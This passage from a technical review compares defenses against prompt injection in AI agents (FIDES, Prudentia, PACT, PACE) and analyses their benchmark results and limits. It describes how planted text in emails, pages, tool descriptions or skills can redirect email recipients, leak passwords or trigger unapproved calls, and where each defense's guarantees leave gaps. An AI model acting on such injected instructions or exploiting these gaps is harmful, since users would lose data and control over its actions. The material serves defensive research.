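For tools that send data out, designers can accept a call that passes either policy. Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel, for example, allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, the user must approve it. An injection could therefore still cause an unwanted message, though not a leak. Costa and colleagues found such cases in their tests, including Slack messages that contained no links and revealed nothing confidential, and counted them as actions the policy allowed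 rather than as successful attacks.

The formal guarantee on confidentiality is also limited to direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which roughly means that for a given sequence of steps, changing the secret data can't change what the agent writes to public places. But the secrets may influence which steps the agent takes, so someone who can watch its tool calls might learn a little about them. Preventing this would mean banning nearly every public action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

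### Hiding results and opening them

When an ordinary ReAct agent with labels reads its first email, the email taints the context, and every later call that requires a trusted context fails.

FIDES postpones that moment. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the current context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this for individual fields, so the planner might see the date and amount of a bank payment but only a placeholder for the description. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them and store the answer in a new variable. This is the dual-LLM pattern, except that FIDES hides only the data that would taint the context.

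Unlike CaMeL's planner, FIDES's planner can also open a variable. The variable's contents then enter the planner's context, which takes on their label. The planner can still search, read and answer the user, but it cannot call tools under the trusted-action policy for the rest of the run.

Costa and colleagues illustrate these choices with three requests about a user's latest emails.

The first is to forward the emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches them, receives a variable in their place and passes it to the messaging tool. The emails never enter the planner's context, so the context stays trusted.

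If the user wants a summary instead, the planner has a quarantined model write one and forwards the variable that holds it. If the planner opened the emails and summarized them itself, the gate would block the message. A planted instruction could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted too, but it would block every summary of untrusted emails.

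The third request is to create a calendar event if any of the emails contains a meeting request. The planner's next step now depends on what is in the emails, so it queries the quarantined model for whether there is a meeting request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. The planner then reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

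Strictly speaking, the yes or no is untrusted and taints the context. FIDES therefore adds the data's type to the label. It orders types by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no value through a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no but block untrusted free text, because a single yes or no can hardly contain an instruction. An attacker could still get a fake meeting added to the user's calendar, but couldn't make the agent do something unrelated to calendars.

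Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks into three groups, which correspond to the three requests. The agent can complete 26 of the tasks without any model reading untrusted text. Another 51 need a quarantined model. The remaining 20 are data-dependent, meaning the right next step depends on what the data contains. Most of these are in banking and Slack, where they make up more than 40% of the tasks.

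### FIDES on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. These counts exclude attacks that AgentDojo's scoring had misjudged or that did no harm. Hiding untrusted text in variables therefore stopped most of the attacks, but the planner could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either agent. The security guarantee thus comes from the policies, and the variables are meant to keep the agent useful under them.

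The table gives task completion rates with GPT-4o and no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks, averaged over the four environments. It completed about 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points.

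Travel is the exception because its policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks. The basic agent lost no performance there, while FIDES had to work with variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Costa and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and found that most were intended. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the gate blocks the payment once the agent has read the file. Other failures were mistakes by the model. In one Slack task, the planner asked for a list of channels even though the user had named the channel, and the list tainted the context unnecessarily.

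One of the successes was also doubtful. The user had asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but never opened the descriptions. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy because the context was still trusted.

The labels in this test were better than any real deployment could expect. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This kept the experiment clean, but it also meant the labels covered every attack in advance. A company labeling its own data has to guess where attacks will come from. The evaluation also left out the most distinctive part of the design, the forced yes-or-no answers, which Costa and colleagues found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

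### Prudentia and the ten-item to-do list

FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies, so the planner may open a variable it doesn't need and then be unable to send an email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* introduces Prudentia, which runs on the FIDES code but includes each tool's policy in its description and shows the planner the label of its own context. The gate is unchanged, so if the planner misinterprets the policies, the user gets more approval requests but the agent is no less secure.

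Prudentia also adds a plan tool. Before the planner opens a variable, it is supposed to call this tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterward. The tool only acknowledges the answer. It is meant to make the model reason before it taints its context, and perhaps identify that a quarantined model could do the job.

The third addition is endorsement, where the user can vouch for a piece of untrusted data instead of approving individual tool calls. The software then relabels the data as trusted, and the planner can open it without tainting the context.

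Suppose a user asks the agent to work through a ten-item to-do list in an email, and each item needs one consequential action. The email is harmless, but its label is U. The planner has to open the email because it cannot plan the tasks without reading them.

- **Without endorsement**, opening the email taints the context. Each of the ten actions then fails the trusted-action check, and the user has to approve all ten.
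- **With endorsement**, the user reads the email once and confirms that the agent may rely on it. The context stays trusted, and the agent does the ten jobs without asking again.

CaMeL can't do this kind of task at all.

Endorsement isn't always the better choice. In one recorded run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The planner determined that it wouldn't need any restricted tools after reading the appointments and the email, so it opened both without asking for endorsement. This made the context untrusted but blocked none of the remaining steps, and the user had nothing to approve.

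The same run shows how much the policies leave to the model. The mailbox held two messages about password resets, one from the company's own address and one from an AOL account. The planner chose the first and gave the user the right link. But the policies treat a reply to the user as harmless, so no check would have stopped the planner from passing on the link from the other message.

Endorsing a text takes less effort than approving ten actions separately, but the user must judge whether everything the agent might do because of the text is acceptable, which is arguably harder than judging ten specific actions. If the user overlooked a planted eleventh item, the trusted-action policy would let the agent carry it out along with the rest. The Prudentia paper rejects the equivalent shortcut for confidentiality, in which the user would mark secret data as free to share. It argues that whether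 sharing is appropriate depends on the situation, which the user can judge better when approving a particular call. Much the same argument applies to endorsement, at least when the text is long or the tools are powerful.

*APPA* (2026), a later design, tries to reduce interruptions at a different point, after a check has blocked a call. Its software then searches a set of registered policy changes for one that would let the agent continue.

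### Counting approvals

Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask for approval before many consequential actions. Prudentia's developers argue that a defended agent should be compared with an agent like that, rather than with an unsafe one that acts freely. They propose two metrics for this comparison.

Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task i, out of n tasks, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of tool calls in that run that fail the policy check and so need a person. The human-approval load is the total over the tasks the agent completes:

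Load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over completed tasks

The task completion rate under at most k approvals, or TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than k approvals each:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks the agent completes on its own, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary task completion rate with a person always available. Endorsement reduces the load the to-do list adds from 10 to 1, so the task counts from TCR@1 upward instead of only from TCR@10.

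The Prudentia paper argues that earlier work made deterministic defenses look worse than they are by comparing the defended agent's task completion without human approvals (TCR@0) with the undefended agent's completion with unlimited approvals (TCR@∞). The paper's results support this for some models. With o3-mini, FIDES completes 50.1% of tasks without approvals and 64.3% with them, slightly more than the basic agent's 62.5%. With GPT-4o, however, unlimited approvals raise FIDES only from 50.3% to 56.3%, against 72.2% for the basic agent. Most of the gap remains in that case because GPT-4o handles variables poorly.

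### Prudentia on AgentDojo

The table gives the approval load for each agent on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs, with TCR@0 in brackets. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action, while the other three ask only when a call fails a policy check.

| Agent | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 (24.3%) | 48.6 (32.8%) | 59.4 (28.0%) | 52.0 (35.1%) |
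| Basic with labels | 32.4 (35.5%) | 34.6 (42.5%) | 39.4 (38.4%) | 40.4 (43.4%) |
| FIDES | 18.8 (50.1%) | 36.8 (53.2%) | 7.8 (50.3%) | 41.3 (57.1%) |
| Prudentia | 16.4 (59.1%) | 19.2 (59.4%) | 23.8 (42.5%) | 7.3 (72.7%) |

With o3-mini, adding labels to the basic agent removed a third of the approvals without changing how many tasks it completed. Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, removed many more. Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES, and the difference is within the variation between runs. Its advantage was clearer in the share of tasks completed without any approval, 59.1% against 50.1% for FIDES.

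These figures come from the appendix of *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, and some statements in the paper's main text don't match them. Just after discussing the load with o3-mini, the main text reports that labels raised TCR@0 by 9.7 points and FIDES raised it by a further 10.7. Those are the gains with o4-mini; the gains with o3-mini were larger, at 11.2 and 14.6 points.

Two broader claims are more misleading. The text says that labels and FIDES reduce approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, without naming a model. That range fits o3-mini, but with o4-mini the factor was only 1.4 for the basic agent with labels and 1.3 for FIDES. The text also says that Prudentia consistently needs fewer approvals than every alternative. This is true of the three reasoning models but not of GPT-4o, where Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks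 alone.

The effect of giving a model the policies seems to depend heavily on the model. GPT-4o did worse when given them, while GPT-5 did far better, with its load falling from 41.3 to 7.3. Stronger reasoning models probably benefit more because planning around security rules takes reasoning. If the pattern holds, the models of late 2026 should gain at least as much as GPT-5 did.

The measure ignores tasks the agent doesn't complete, so a low load can also result from failure and means little without the completion rate. FIDES has a low load of 7.8 with GPT-4o partly because it completed far fewer tasks than the basic agent, and the tasks it missed may well have been the ones that needed approvals.

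The absolute numbers are also small. With o3-mini, the basic agent needed about 48 approvals for about 61 completed tasks, or 0.8 per completed task, compared with about 0.24 for Prudentia. Raising the number of approvals allowed per task from none to one increases the basic agent's completion rate from 24.3% to 54.4% and Prudentia's from 59.1% to 66.1%. So on AgentDojo, the choice is mostly between one interruption per task and none. That difference matters a lot for an agent that works overnight, but less for one whose user is at the screen. Longer jobs, like the ten-item list, would presumably widen the gap, but AgentDojo has few of them.

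Prudentia's extra planning makes it more expensive. With GPT-4o, it cost an estimated 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, depending on the environment, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels. It also took more turns, averaging 10.8 on Slack tasks with o4-mini, compared with 6.9 for FIDES and 5.3 for the basic agent with labels. Prudentia's developers hadn't tried to reduce these costs and expect they could fall considerably.

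### WASP, where the agent never needs to read

On WASP, no injection diverted Prudentia with any of the four models tested (GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini), and it never needed an approval. The basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.65 approvals per task. Prudentia also completed more tasks than the basic agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and the same number in the other. On Reddit with o3-mini, it completed 58.3% of tasks, against 25.0% for the basic agent, which the planted instructions often confused.

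But WASP's user tasks are posting a comment or upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read the post. The software put all text written by users into variables and treated the buttons and text boxes as trusted, so Prudentia could do every task without opening a variable. Its planner never had to weigh endorsement against approval, and its developers say that FIDES would perform about as well. The test confirms that hiding untrusted text works when the agent doesn't need it. It doesn't measure how Prudentia handles tasks where the agent has to read that text, which is the problem it was built for.

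The comparison with the basic agent is also a little unfair, because a user would not face both its attack success rates and its approval load in full. The attack success rates on WASP assume that nobody stops the agent, while the approval load assumes that someone reviews every consequential action. On AgentDojo, the same paper assumes that such a reviewer would stop every attack.

### What the approval counts leave out

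Prudentia's developers counted approvals only in successful runs without an attack. They explain that in most failed runs the agent kept trying actions that the policy blocked, and that a real user would soon have noticed and given up. That is reasonable, but the user would have seen some approval requests before giving up. With o3-mini, Prudentia failed about 30% of AgentDojo tasks even with unlimited approvals, so the number of interruptions in practice would be higher than the reported load.

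The study also assumes that reviewers are always right. No person reviewed calls in these experiments. Instead, the software counted the calls that would have needed approval and treated each one as approved. On AgentDojo, the claim that no attack would succeed depends on a person rejecting every malicious call that reaches them. Planted text can't change the labels, so they can guarantee that the agent asks for approval, but not that the person decides correctly. Fewer requests should make it easier for people to pay attention to each one, but the study doesn't test this. Prudentia's developers left the design of the approval screen to future work and warned that attackers might try to manipulate what it shows. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* found only a limited literature on human approval of agents' actions, even though most coding agents depend on it.

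Approvals also catch mistakes unrelated to attacks. An agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong file may be working in a trusted context, in which case the gate will not stop the deletion. Prudentia's developers accept that labels can replace approval only as a protection against attacks. A company that removed its approval prompts because the labels made them unnecessary for security would also lose their protection against mistakes.

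Finally, both designs assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. If someone hides an instruction in a tool's description, the instruction enters the planner's context with a trusted label, and every later check treats the context as clean. Both papers exclude such attacks, which limits the guarantee for agents that use tools from outside suppliers.

### FIDES in Microsoft's products

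In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. According to Microsoft's documentation, it works only in Python so far, with a .NET version to follow.

The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. It can read reports, read and write files, and post public comments. When it reads a report from a stranger, its context becomes untrusted, and the gate blocks any attempt to write a file. If planted text gets the agent to read a file of passwords, the context becomes private as well, and the gate blocks public comments. Both attacks fail even if the model follows the planted text. The software blocks such calls by default, but developers can have it ask the user instead. They can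 also run it in a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything.

Protection depends heavily on the labels that developers supply, and Microsoft's pages give different defaults for a tool left unlabeled. The software treats the tool's output as trusted and public according to the announcement, but as untrusted and public according to the documentation. The untrusted default is much safer against injection. With either default, if a developer forgot to label a tool that reads confidential records, the permitted-flow check would presumably let the agent publish them.

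GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, also has experimental support, but only for selected GitHub tools. GitHub's server can now label content in its results, marking content from public repositories as public and untrusted and content from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is simple to apply, but it treats everything in a private repository as safe to act on, including text a colleague pasted in from outside.

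These products use the labels, the policy checks and, in Agent Framework, the variables and the quarantined model. They don't yet include Prudentia's main idea, planners that take the labels and policies into account, which Microsoft lists as a future direction. Microsoft's current approval requests are basic. They show the tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft has asked developers how to explain more clearly why approval is needed.

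## Checking each argument and effect of a tool call: PACT and PACE

FIDES and Prudentia restrict an agent once untrusted data has entered its context. PACT, PACE and ToolFence, three designs from 2026, let the planner read such data freely, but they check each tool call it proposes. PACT checks the source of every argument (a value the planner passes to the tool). PACE and ToolFence also check whether the user's request authorizes what the call would do.

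### The body and the recipient

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, introduce PACT with an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to boss@company.com. The body of the email has to come from the page, but the recipient must not, or anyone who can write on the page could redirect the email to themselves. A rule that blocks every email influenced by the page would stop the user's summary, while a rule that allows such emails would let the page's content determine the recipient.

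PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) gives each tool a contract that assigns one of six roles to every argument. Each role has a default for how trustworthy the argument's value must be.

| Role | Examples | Least trusted source allowed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | The user |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes a database | The user or the agent's own software, depending on the tool |
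| Credential | Password, API key | The agent's own software |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | Any source, including a web page |
| Selector | Object ID, search filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | "Overwrite" or "dry run" setting | Conservative default |

The page can therefore supply the body, whose role is content, but not the recipient, whose role is target. PACT assigns roles separately for each tool because an argument's name doesn't always determine its role. For example, a "query" is harmless text in a search tool but a command in a tool that edits a database.

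### The check before each call

PACT ranks sources in this order:

trusted > user > tool output > external

"Trusted" covers constants that the agent's own software generates, and "user" covers what the user wrote. Structured results from internal tools count as tool output. Web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services are external.

Every value carries a tag with three parts: the set of sources it came from (O), its trust level (t) and any conditions that the software must clear before the agent uses it (B). When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all the sources and conditions and takes the lower trust level:

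merge(⟨O₁, t₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, t₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(t₁, t₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

A summary that mixes the user's words with text from the page is therefore external.

The contract gives each argument a minimum trust level t_min, a set F of forbidden sources and a set R of further conditions. Just before a tool runs, PACT checks three things for every argument:

- its trust level is high enough (t ≥ t_min);
- none of its sources is forbidden (O ∩ F = ∅);
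- the software has cleared every condition in B and R.

If any argument fails the check, the tool doesn't run. 99% of checks took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The check depends only on what has happened so far, so the planner can keep changing its plan, as in any ReAct loop.

The list of sources matters when data passes through several tools. Combining values can never raise their trust level, but a tool's contract can give its output a higher trust level than the page the tool processed. The output's sources still include the page, so a later tool that forbids web sources will reject it. When Fan and colleagues removed this record of earlier steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

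Developers can write a contract at four levels of detail.

- **L0** treats the call as a single unit and requires the highest trust for every argument. It would block the summary, and even an email that the user had dictated in full.
- **L1** sets one minimum trust level for all of a tool's arguments. If the minimum is "user", the body fails. If it is "external", an attacker's address passes.
- **L2** applies a separate requirement to each role, so it allows the summary and blocks the attacker's address.
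- **L3** adds narrow exceptions to L2. A trusted procedure can certify a value that failed a check, but the value keeps its record of sources, and the certificate is valid only for the roles it names.

### Why one decision per call is not enough

Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor with a single trust requirement per tool must sometimes make a mistake. The proof compares two calls to the same email tool. In the first, which sends a summary for the user, the user supplies the recipient and the page supplies the body. In the second, which is an attack, the page supplies both. The monitor checks only whether a call has any external argument, and both calls do, so it must either block both or allow both. A contract with separate requirements for the recipient and the body allows the summary and blocks the attack.

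The proof is sound, but it doesn't apply to CaMeL or FIDES as their developers describe them, because the policies of both can set separate requirements for the recipient and the body. Fan and colleagues present both as designs that decide on whole calls.

The larger difference from FIDES is that PACT doesn't check the context in which the planner chose the call. The agent can therefore read a page and then send an email without asking anyone. But planted text could also prompt a harmful call whose arguments all come from acceptable sources. Fan and colleagues say that PACT's guarantee doesn't cover these "tool-selection attacks", or harmful text in an argument that is allowed to contain outside content. For example, a page could still put a false claim or a phishing link in the summary that goes to the boss.

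### PACT with correct labels

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule alone by giving PACT the correct role for every argument and the correct source for every value. The test had 17 scenarios involving email, files, code, calendars and similar tools. The results imply that 9 of the scenarios were legitimate calls and 8 were attacks.

| Defense | Legitimate calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
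| None | 100% | 0% |
| FIDES (reimplemented) | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL (reimplemented) | 33.3% | 100% |
| PACT, level L2 | 100% | 100% |

Fan and colleagues wrote their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL for this test, to compare ways of enforcing trust rather than the full systems. Their version of FIDES missed five of the eight attacks, whereas the full system stopped every injection in its developers' tests. The table is therefore better evidence about whole-call rules than about either full system.

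PACT blocked every attack at all four levels of detail, but the share of legitimate work it allowed rose from 8.3% at L0 to 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2 and L3. It also made no mistakes in 50 further scenarios, 25 attacks written with knowledge of the mechanism, 30 attacks written after the contracts were final, or 75 tests in which the agent replanned over 5, 10 or 20 steps.

When the software has perfect information, a perfect score mostly confirms that it applies its rule correctly. The scenarios also suit the rule, because each legitimate call uses outside data only where the rule permits it, which isn't always true of real requests.

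### PACT on AgentDojo

In the second stage, software had to infer the roles and sources itself. It wrote contracts for 74 tools from their names, descriptions and argument types. During each run, it compared arguments with earlier values, checking first for exact matches and then for recognizable transformations. A language model classified many of the remaining cases. If the source of a recipient or command was unclear, the software assigned it low trust. The final check is deterministic, but some of the information it uses is not.

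The table gives each model's task completion rate on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and, in brackets, the number of attacks that failed. The published percentages correspond to 27 attacks per model, one for each attacker goal, rather than the benchmark's 629 combinations.

| Model | No defense | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% (25) | 11.3% (27) | 18.6% (27) |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% (24) | 29.9% (27) | 45.4% (27) |
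| Qwen-max | 46.4% (26) | 29.9% (27) | 38.1% (27) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% (26) | 28.9% (27) | 42.3% (27) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% (24) | 30.9% (27) | 46.4% (27) |

Fan and colleagues call the last three models the strongest, although Qwen-plus completed more tasks than any of them when undefended. On these three, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. For Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the share of attacks PACT stopped is 96.3% (26 of 27) in the paper's text but 100% in its table.

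PACT clearly completes more tasks than CaMeL, but its security result rests on very few attacks. Without a defense, only one of the 27 attacks succeeded against Qwen-max, one against Qwen2.5-72B and three against GPT-4o-mini, so PACT's perfect score on these models means that it stopped five attacks that would otherwise have worked. A version of FIDES in the same test was no better at stopping attacks than no defense. This again conflicts with the results its developers reported, and suggests that its policies were missing or very permissive.

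CaMeL also completed far fewer tasks here than in its developers' tests, where it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without a defense. Part of the difference is due to the weaker models used here, which completed at most 60.8% even without a defense. But CaMeL also kept only about half to two-thirds of the undefended performance on these three models, compared with about nine-tenths in its developers' tests. Weaker models probably struggle to write the programs that CaMeL needs, and Ma and colleagues' rerun with GPT-4o-mini gave a similarly low completion rate.

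### Why completion falls outside the controlled test

Much of PACT's low completion rate comes from the models themselves. On the three models with the undisputed perfect score, PACT's completion rate was 4 to 14 points below the undefended agent's. Fan and colleagues attribute this gap to wrong labels. On 20 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services, their software assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right source to 77.4%.

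Mislabeling a message body as a target blocks legitimate work, while mislabeling a recipient as content can let an attacker's address through. In a controlled test with 10% of the roles randomly mislabeled, PACT still allowed 95.5% of legitimate work and blocked 94.5% of attacks. Systematic mistakes did much more damage. When every target was labeled "content", PACT blocked only 40% of attacks. Fan and colleagues consider labeling a tool's output as more trusted than it is the most serious error, because no later check compensates for it.

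Wrong labels are probably only part of the explanation. AgentDojo's users often ask the agent to take a target from outside data, for example to pay the bill in a certain file. The account number in that file is external, so by default PACT should block the payment even if every label is correct. L3 exceptions could allow some of these calls, but someone would have to define the trusted procedures.

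*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes the distinction needed in these cases, between tool output that completes a user's instruction and output that would extend it. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the search result has to supply the file's identifier, which completes the instruction. If the same result contains a request to send a copy to someone else, following that request would extend the instruction. The identifier and the extra recipient come from the same source, so the software has to check what the user authorized as well as where each value came from.

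PACT had few tests in actual use. In a seven-day trial with 280 calls to 15 tools, it blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. Setting up the contracts beforehand took 75 minutes. Fan and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a small trial. They tested attacks designed with knowledge of how PACT works only in controlled scenarios, not against the software that infers the labels.

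### Why a review before installation cannot settle safety

PACT relies on accurate contracts, and FIDES and Prudentia assume that tool descriptions are honest. But many agents use tools and "skills" from outside suppliers. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent reads before doing a particular kind of job. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PACE* that reviewing each tool or skill before installing it often can't justify dropping the checks at run time.

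Their example is a skill for sending mail. Its code sends whatever body the model gives it, and written instructions tell the model how to compose that body. In a safe version, they tell the model to fill in a fixed template, and in a malicious version, to copy a password from its context. The code and interface are identical, so someone reviewing only the code would reach the same verdict on both versions.

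Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem with two conditions:

1. The review reaches the same judgment on a safe version and a leaking version.
2. An attacker can create a situation in which the leaking version does leak.

A reviewer who waives run-time checks for the safe version must then also waive them for the leaking version, so a review process that never permits a leak must keep the checks for both. The proof takes a few lines, and most of the argument is showing that the first condition holds. It holds for the mail skill if reviewers look only at the code. If they also read the instructions, it holds when a change of wording alters what the model does without the reviewers noticing any difference.

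The theorem doesn't apply if the review can tell the two versions apart, or if the code fully determines what the tool sends and secret data can't influence the values the model passes to it. A review can also reject plainly malicious tools, but no reviewer can try a skill in every situation an attacker might later create. Li and colleagues also describe a problem they call trust inversion, in which the reviewer relies on the skill's own description, so the attacker has written the evidence for approving it.

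### How PACE handles a call

Just before a tool runs, the software has more information to work with, including the actual arguments, a record of what the agent has read, and the user's authenticated request. It can also still stop the call. PACE, short for "Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement", decides at that point, in four phases.

1. **Propose.** The software freezes the call's arguments and links each one to earlier values in a graph that records how data has moved during the task. It also lists the effects that the tool's specification says the call would have.
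2. **Cut and certify.** It looks for paths in the graph from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, and works out how to cut them. Separately, it checks whether the user's request authorizes the listed effects.
3. **Enforce.** It carries out the decision before the tool runs. It can allow or block the call, restrict it to read-only access, cap its budget or rewrite an argument.
4. **Finalize.** It records what happened and adds any returned values to the graph, ready for the next call.

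The second phase relies on permissions that a separate step derives from the user's request. Each permission specifies the allowed purpose of an action, the resources and arguments it may use, how much it may do and when the permission expires. The separate step uses no web pages, tool results or text written by the planner, so planted text can't directly create or widen a permission. The check then applies nine tests to each effect, including whether a permission exists, whether the arguments match it, whether the call would reveal confidential data or leave lasting changes, and whether any budget remains.

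The path check gives each link in the graph a weight and looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the risky data from the unsafe effect. Earlier steps can't be undone, so the check can cut only links that belong to the current call. It can either remove every argument that risky data has reached or block the call. Removing an argument is rarely acceptable, because the software can't determine whether the model would have proposed the same call without it, so in practice the check almost always blocks the call.

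PACT's email example shows how the two checks can conflict. The user asks for a summary to be emailed to a particular address, and the body of the email comes from an untrusted page. If the rules count sending an email as an unsafe effect, the path check will propose blocking it. The authority check will approve it because the user asked for an email to that address, so the outcome depends on which check takes precedence. If the page had supplied the recipient, the authority check would also reject the email.

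### The certified version is not the tested version

PACE has two configurations that resolve this disagreement differently. In PACE-C, the certified configuration, a call must pass both checks. If the software rewrites an argument, it checks the new call before running it. The formal guarantees apply to this configuration. No path that PACE tracks can lead from protected data to an unsafe effect, provided the specifications are complete and the labels are correct.

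All the experiments used the other configuration, PACE-P, which is more permissive in three ways. It can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check approves it. It can repair certain calls without rechecking the result. It can also release a low-impact call that fails the permission or budget test, if the specification lists the effect as reversible, temporary and sending nothing outside.

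In the email example, PACE-P would send the summary, while PACE-C would probably block it. Once PACE-P restores the call, content from the page can again reach the outgoing message, even though the user authorized the message. PACE-P still provides a narrower guarantee that, if the permissions and specifications are correct, planted text can cause an unauthorized outward or irreversible effect only through one of the repairs. But the test results can't show whether an agent would remain useful under the full guarantee.

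### PACE on eight benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested PACE-P with three models on eight benchmarks: AgentDojo, AgentDyn, WASP and five others, which include attacks through tool descriptions and an agent's stored memory. They compared it with other defenses in 79 combinations of model and attack type. PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of them, tied for the lowest in 14 and had a higher rate than another defense in three. With two of the defenses that beat it, agents completed almost none of the users' tasks.

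The table gives results without a defense and with PACE-P. The attack success rates are for the most successful type of attack in each case.

| Benchmark and measure | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success | 48.0% → 0% | 99.8% → 5.1% | 100% → 8.1% |
| AgentDojo, task completion | 62.6% → 59.7% | 75.7% → 75.3% | 73.8% → 72.1% |
| AgentDyn, attack success | 32.5% → 0% | 19.5% → under 1% | 19.5% → 0% |
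| AgentDyn, task completion | 63.4% → 60.5% | 65.0% → 63.6% | 74.8% → 73.6% |
| WASP, attack success | 19.1% → 7.1% | 9.5% → 0% | 4.8% → 0% |
| WASP, task completion | 78.6% → 92.9% | 79.8% → 91.7% | 86.9% → 95.2% |

PACE-P also lowered the highest attack success rate on MCPTox, a benchmark in which the attacker writes a tool's description. The rate fell from 32.5% to 0% with Qwen, from 56.5% to 2.6% with DeepSeek and from 86.9% to 2.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

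The results that stand out most are on AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed none of the tasks with two of the models and 3.75% with the third, while PACE-P stayed within three points of an undefended agent. But Li and colleagues prepared policies and tool specifications for each benchmark, using its public interfaces and some development tests, then kept them unchanged for the final runs. An agent with unfamiliar tools would need the same preparation.

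Some of the comparisons also look unreliable. When Li and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, up to 28.1% of attacks succeeded with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and up to 36.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Almost none succeeded when Ma and colleagues reran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. CaMeL's protection of control flow doesn't depend on how well a model resists injection, so the difference probably comes from how Li and colleagues adapted CaMeL or scored the attacks. Their ranking of defenses is therefore weaker evidence than the change from an undefended agent to PACE-P.

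### What each part of PACE contributes

A second study used Qwen-3.8-27B and 1,167 cases from the eight benchmarks to test every combination of PACE-P's three parts: the path check, the authority check and what Li and colleagues call boundary adaptation. Boundary adaptation avoids needless refusals by adjusting how the software handles a call at the point of execution. The table shows some of the results. PASB tests attacks on a personal assistant, including attacks through its memory.

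| Measure | No defense | Path check only | Authority check only | Authority check and adaptation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success | 37.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, task completion | 76.8% | 13.6% | 64.6% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| AgentDyn, attack success | 25.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, task completion | 66.7% | 0% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| PASB, attack success | 41.4% | 31.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
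| PASB, task completion | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the protection comes from the authority check. The path check stopped the attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn only by blocking nearly all of the agent's work. Adding it to the other two parts made little difference, except on WASP, where the study had only 24 cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller combination could match every security benefit the full one showed.

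The path check supplies much of PACE-C's formal guarantee, and PACE-C can't overrule it. If the check blocked as much within PACE-C as it did when tested alone, PACE-C would complete few AgentDojo tasks and almost none on AgentDyn. Nobody has measured this, but PACE-P's usefulness seems to depend on being able to overrule the path check.

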